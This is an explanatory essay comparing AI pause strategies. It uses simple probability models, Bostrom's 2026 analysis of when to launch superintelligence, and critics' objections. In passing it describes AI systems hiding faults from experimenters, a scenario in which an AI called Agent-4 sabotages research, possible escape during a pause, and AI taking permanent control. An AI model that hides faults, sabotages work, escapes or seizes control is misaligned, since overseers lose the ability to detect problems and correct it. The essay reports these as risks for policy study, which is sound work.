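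One of Plan A's authors answers that if the governing body started approving AI development, the world would be more or less back in Plan A. He also thinks that safety cases based on containment would justify some scaling. His worry that MIRI's proposed research ban would slow alignment work is a more serious objection than the lack of a written process for resuming development, because a governing body can approve a safety case only if researchers can make one.

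The AI Futures Project believes most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. It has written one for Plan A, including how development continues after each halt, but the scenario doesn't show that researchers would actually find the evidence they need. People often ask how anyone would know it was safe to end a pause. One supporter of pausing replies that it is just as hard to know whether it is safe to keep scaling. Researchers could run experiments on the stronger AI, so the supporter goes too far in saying that scaling would provide no useful evidence except that everyone was still alive. But those experiments might not reveal a fault that the AI was hiding.

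### How far the plans converge

To end a long halt deliberately, governments would need much of what Plan A requires. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, developers would have to show that each advance was safe, and the United States and China would have to agree to it. If the halt collapsed, none of this would be guaranteed. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thinks that a deal against all AI progress can't last forever, and that when it ended the world would have to choose again between a careful plan and a race.

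Even a planned restart would differ from Plan A. MIRI's conditions include one globally monitored project, while Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. One project would be easier to watch and to stop, but fewer independent teams would check its work. After decades of research, people might also understand AI well enough to rely less on containment, or have a new design they could align before building it. They might then let AI pass through top-expert level quickly, instead of holding it there for five years as in Plan A's scenario.

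Supporters of the two plans could agree to begin with a pause. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, and he links to MIRI's agreement as an example of Plan S. Both sides would also set similar conditions for building superintelligence, since Plan A requires very high confidence in alignment and MIRI wants an established consensus that the methods work. They disagree mostly about whether to build top-expert-level AI before anyone has that confidence, so that the AI can help them reach it.

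## Weighing the length of a pause with numbers

Choosing between the plans partly means weighing the risk that a long agreement collapses too soon against the risk that stronger AI causes a catastrophe before people can align it. Some arithmetic can show how large one risk must be to outweigh the other. Nobody knows the right numbers, so the model below is only an illustration, but it shows which numbers matter most.

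### A simple model

Let S be the chance that an agreement lasts as long as a plan needs, and let r be the added chance of catastrophe from using stronger AI. The long plan succeeds with probability S_long. The short plan succeeds with probability (1 − r) × S_short, because the agreement has to last and people also have to avoid a catastrophe with the stronger AI. The plans are equally good when

r = 1 − S_long / S_short.

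If stronger AI adds more risk than this break-even level, the long plan is better.

Suppose the short plan needs 10 years and the long plan 30, round numbers in line with the earlier estimates of how long the research might take. If an agreement has a 50% chance of declining in each decade, S_short is 50% and S_long is 12.5%. The break-even risk is then 75%, so someone who thought stronger AI had a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe should still choose the short plan, because the agreement would so rarely last long enough for the long one. If the chance of decline is only 10% per decade, S_short is 90% and S_long is about 73%, so the long plan is better once r exceeds 19%.

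Both plans must survive the first decade, so the comparison depends on the second and third. If surviving the first decade showed that an agreement was probably sturdy, as in the earlier example of fragile and sturdy agreements, the break-even risk would fall from 75% to 48%. If the risk of decline instead rose to 70% in each later decade, the break-even risk would be 91%. So people could agree on how likely Plan A's deal is to last ten years and still disagree about which plan is better.

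The long plan might also need less than 30 years. In the earlier example, today's AI cut 30 years of research to 16.5 by doing half of it ten times faster. With a 16.5-year plan, the break-even risk would be 36% if the chance of decline is 50% per decade, and 7% if that chance is 10%.

The model also needs a term for AI-assisted research that fails without the AI causing harm along the way. Suppose stronger AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe during the research and, if it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that people accept a persuasive wrong answer and build a misaligned superintelligence. The short plan then succeeds in only 56% of the cases in which the agreement lasts (0.8 × 0.7), so the combined risk is 44%. But people working without stronger AI could also accept a wrong answer. If they had a 20% chance of doing so, the short plan would be 70% as likely to succeed as the long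 one (0.56 / 0.8), given enough time for each, and the risk to compare with the break-even risk would be 30% instead of 44%. A failure that people recognise is less serious, because they can extend the pause and try something else.

### What an unfinished pause is worth

A 30-year halt that collapses after 29 years should have some value, because most of the research would survive, but the calculation so far gives it none. If the chance of a good outcome instead rises in proportion to the share of the planned time that the agreement lasts, a 30-year halt that collapses after 15 years is worth half as much as a complete one. This change helps the long plan more than the short one, because the long plan is more likely to end early. If the chance of decline is 50% per decade, the break-even risk falls from 75% to 42%.

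The benefit might also come mostly at the start. The last row of the table shows the case where the first year of an agreement provides 80% of the total benefit and the rest comes only if the agreement lasts to the end.

| When the benefit comes | 50% chance of decline per decade | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 75% | 51% | 19% |
| In proportion to time | 42% | 27% | 10% |
| 80% in the first year, the rest at the end | 9% | 8% | 4% |

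The percentages in the table are break-even risks. Large early gains favour the long plan because, if one year does most of the good, either plan will probably achieve it. That leaves little reason to accept a dangerous AI in order to finish sooner.

This calculation assumes that a year at today's level of AI is worth as much as a year at a much higher level. Will MacAskill instead considers the value of slowing the intelligence explosion itself. He expects large early gains, with each doubling of the explosion's length adding no more value than the one before, because research usually has diminishing returns and a short delay would do a lot to keep people from being taken by surprise. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He therefore favours a pause at about human level,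 which is closer to Plan A than to a halt now.

Wei Dai thinks longer pauses may be worth disproportionately more, partly because enhanced researchers could make faster progress in later decades, and partly because several problems may all need solutions. Besides technical alignment, he worries about whether AI systems can suffer, how AI might concentrate power, and whether people could resist manipulation by it. Suppose people have a 50% chance of solving one such problem without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the remaining chance of failure. The first decade raises their chance of success from 50% to 75%, and the second raises it to 87.5%. But if they have to solve four such problems, all independent, their chance of solving them all rises from 6% without a pause to 32% after one decade, 59% after two and 77% after three, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

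Dai also thinks people might eventually understand enough to make a nearly ideal decision about AI, such as continuing the pause until the risk was acceptable. The last piece of progress needed to reach that understanding would be far more valuable than the earlier ones.

His arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that later decades are worth little, but it isn't enough to justify a long halt under a fragile agreement. Even with four problems, the second decade is worth only about as much as the first. If the chance of decline is 50% per decade, half of all agreements would never reach the second decade.

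### Published estimates of success

One of Plan A's authors has estimated the chance of a great future in three cases:

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year Plan A that follows the scenario | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

In the crude slowdown, governments enforce strict caps on compute. They can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so they slow both equally. Ten years of this would add 30 percentage points to the chance of a great future, and running the slowdown well would add another 45. These are one person's judgements, and others at the AI Futures Project may disagree.

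The 95% seems to assume that the deal lasts, as it does in the scenario. But the same author cites a 50% chance that a deal would decline within ten years. If the chance of a great future after a decline were the same 20% as with no slowdown, the overall chance would be about 58% under Plan A (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%) and 35% under the crude slowdown. The real figures could be higher if some of the research was still useful after the deal failed, or lower if stockpiled chips made the following race more dangerous.

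The estimate also implies that stronger AI and wrong answers about alignment would together cause failure in no more than 5% of well-run cases. At that risk, the short plan does better almost everywhere in the earlier table. MIRI's researchers would probably put the risk many times higher, since they expect people using AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers. The author gives no figure for a long halt like MIRI's. The crude slowdown is a poor substitute for such a halt because it would last only ten years and might still let AI become much stronger.

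Lifland thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A if the deal were very unlikely to decline. In the simple model, the long plan would also be better if both agreements were certain to last and stronger AI added any risk.

### Deaths and disasters during a pause

Waiting also means that some people would die before superintelligence could help them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 1.9 billion over 30 years at the present rate. An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, which would prevent many deaths and much suffering.

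A pause would not be responsible for all of those deaths. Even without one, new treatments would usually need trials, factories and doctors, and narrow AI could produce some treatments during a halt. Plan A would also provide many of the medical benefits before superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario for Plan A, people have cancer cures by 2035, so most of the deaths caused by delay would occur under the long plan.

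About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. For someone who cares only about people alive today and expects aligned superintelligence to end nearly all deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year of research on nearly finished systems could easily lower the risk that much, but the thirtieth year of a halt might not, especially if progress had slowed or the remaining risk was only a few percent.

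Other catastrophes could happen during the wait. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. The longer people delay, the more the risk from AI should fall and the more these other risks add up. At some point another year of delay would do more harm than good, and Scott Alexander expects that point to come after decades rather than centuries. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation, the total risk over 30 years is 3%, which is much smaller than most estimates of AI risk. At 1% a year the total would be 26%, and superintelligence would be much more valuable as protection.

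### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In his 2026 paper, he asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people already alive count, and he leaves future generations for later work. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where the patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime.

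The first version is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

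The second version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, everyone has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. The best time to launch is when the expected loss from another year of ordinary deaths equals the expected gain from safer AI. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch when it has fallen to about 19%. They would therefore wait eight months if the risk started at 20%, and more than nine years if it started at 50%. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

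| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand case, but a commenter who reimplemented the model found that it should be about 31.4. Very fast progress keeps the wait short because the work is soon done, and very slow progress can also favour an early launch because waiting achieves little. Long waits make sense mostly when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

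Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should launch at once. If they are also reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, they should wait 1.1 years, and launching would still carry about an 18% chance of killing everyone.

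The assumption about ordinary deaths makes a short wait look worse than it would be. A constant 1-in-40 chance gives the right average lifespan, but it means 2.5% of people die each year from the start. The real figure is about 0.8%, because most people are far from old age, and it would rise slowly as today's population aged. With realistic death rates, the same calculation gives a best wait of roughly ten years in the 20% case, instead of eight months. That is about as long as Plan A's delay, even with no weight given to future generations.

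### Why Bostrom prefers a late, short pause

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then drops to between 5% and 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

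On these assumptions, the first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, while the next five years, at 5% a year, would cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. The best pause is therefore often either 3.6 months or 1.3 years. Bostrom chose those lengths for the fast periods, so the exact answers are not very informative. More usefully, the results suggest that people should pause development when they are learning fastest and resume it when learning slows.

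The best pause can still be several years if the risk is high. In the model, it is 6.3 years for a system that is available immediately and has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. In one version of the model, the length also depends on safety tests with uncertain results, and people decide after each test whether to continue. If the system is five years away and research before then cuts the risk by 5% a year, testing increases the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

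Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his cases, people should speed up development to reach the period of fast learning sooner. Davidson doesn't go that far, but when asked to choose between an international pause now and one in two years, he picked the later one because AI could greatly speed up work on the problems he was discussing. He still supports efforts to make a pause possible, since people may need one by then.

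Plan A also has a late pause, but it is longer than most of Bostrom's and follows years of slow development. Bostrom's model assumes that people can have a dangerous system ready and choose when to launch it. That might be wrong. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 sabotages research before its company has decided what to do with it. If the AI might escape during the pause, reaching the pause quickly carries a risk that the calculation leaves out.

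Bostrom stresses that his calculations don't support any particular policy, because nobody can set the date of superintelligence at will, and a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For instance, governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI work to places with less public oversight. A pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other, or it could turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and work on safety while it is still ahead, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. He thinks the American and Chinese governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if the two countries' projects were level.

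One commenter objected that many of these dangers come from pauses that fail or that governments design badly. But anyone choosing between policies has to consider how likely each one is to fail, and the simple model includes that probability.

### Critics of counting only people alive today

Most of the critics reject the choice to count only existing people. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone in the way of a personal goal. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, people today might never have been born.

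Another critic, Jan Kulveit, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. In terms of the surgery comparison, he wrote, this is like a planner deciding when to operate without asking the patient. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom similarly argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

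Bostrom replied that he sees this standpoint as only one part of a reasonable moral view, and thinks it's worth knowing what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't show that voters would accept an 18% chance of human extinction in return for longer lives. Haggstrom expects most people to find such an offer absurd.

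The interests of people alive today also conflict. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best launch date earlier. Several commenters doubted that everyone would receive the new treatments, and one suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. If so, average life expectancy would rise very little, and only a tiny risk would be worth taking for it.

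Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper without its many qualifications. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but he added that a pause might make sense at the very end.

### Counting future generations

Even a little concern for future people changes Bostrom's results a great deal. The commenter who found the mistake in the table calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The chance of extinction at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they were willing to give up half their life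 expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in the paper's table.

If future generations count fully, deaths during the wait matter much less than whether humanity survives, because far more people might live in the future than are alive now. The main reason to hurry is then the risk that something else will destroy civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI. According to Bostrom's account of the model, people should wait until the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch is no higher than the yearly risk from other catastrophes. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people would accept more risk.

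The next table applies this rule to a starting AI risk of 20% or 50%, with research cutting the risk by a tenth each year. It assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that another catastrophe destroys civilisation. Unlike Binder's rule, it also includes the possibility that the agreement breaks down. In that case, somebody races to superintelligence and the chance of a good outcome falls by half. These assumptions are all illustrative.

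| Chance that the agreement declines, per decade | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 years | 38 years |
| 10% | 12 years | 21 years |
| 50% | No wait | 6 years |

If the agreement is certain to last, counting future generations fully lengthens the pause from eight months to 29 years. But if the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing in each decade and the starting risk is 20%, the danger of a later race outweighs the benefit of more research. People who care enormously about the future could therefore still prefer a short plan if they doubted that any agreement would last. The result also depends on how bad the later race would be, since the danger of collapse would be no reason to hurry if the outcome were no worse than that of launching on the same day.

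The calculation leaves out how the delay affects the research. Stronger AI might let people cut the risk by more than a tenth a year, which would favour Plan A. Using it might also cause a catastrophe, which r represents in the simple model.

### Surviving without being in control

Besides extinction, people worry that an AI might let humans live comfortably but take control of nearly everything else, so that humanity could never again decide its own future. Bostrom's calculation would count this as a success if everyone lived for centuries. One supporter of Plan S thinks that if humanity avoided extinction under Plan A, it would almost certainly lose control in this way. He expects Plan S to be better at preventing that loss of control, even if Plan A is modestly better at preventing extinction, because a longer halt would give people more chances to take this danger seriously.

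He doesn't explain why loss of control would be almost certain, and under Plan A people are supposed to hand over power only to AI they are very sure is aligned. But the distinction can change the answer even with much more moderate numbers. Suppose stronger AI adds a 10% chance of extinction and a 25% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. Somebody who cares only about survival would use 10% for r, while somebody who considers both outcomes catastrophic would use 35%. If the chance of decline is 30% per decade and the benefit of a pause builds up in proportion to time, the break-even risk is 27%. The first person should choose the short plan and the second should choose the long one, even though they agree on the probabilities.

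A powerful minority could also take permanent control by using AI that obeys them. One of Bostrom's critics considers this a likely result of almost solving alignment, and thinks that being at the mercy of such people for centuries could be worse than death. A longer pause would give societies more time to prevent such a takeover, but only if they used the time to spread power more widely. The pause itself might also make permanent control by a few more likely, since Bostrom warns that a worldwide system for enforcing a ban could grow into a totalitarian government. People who prefer the long plan because they fear a permanent loss of control would therefore need to count this danger too, which would grow with each decade the system remained in place.
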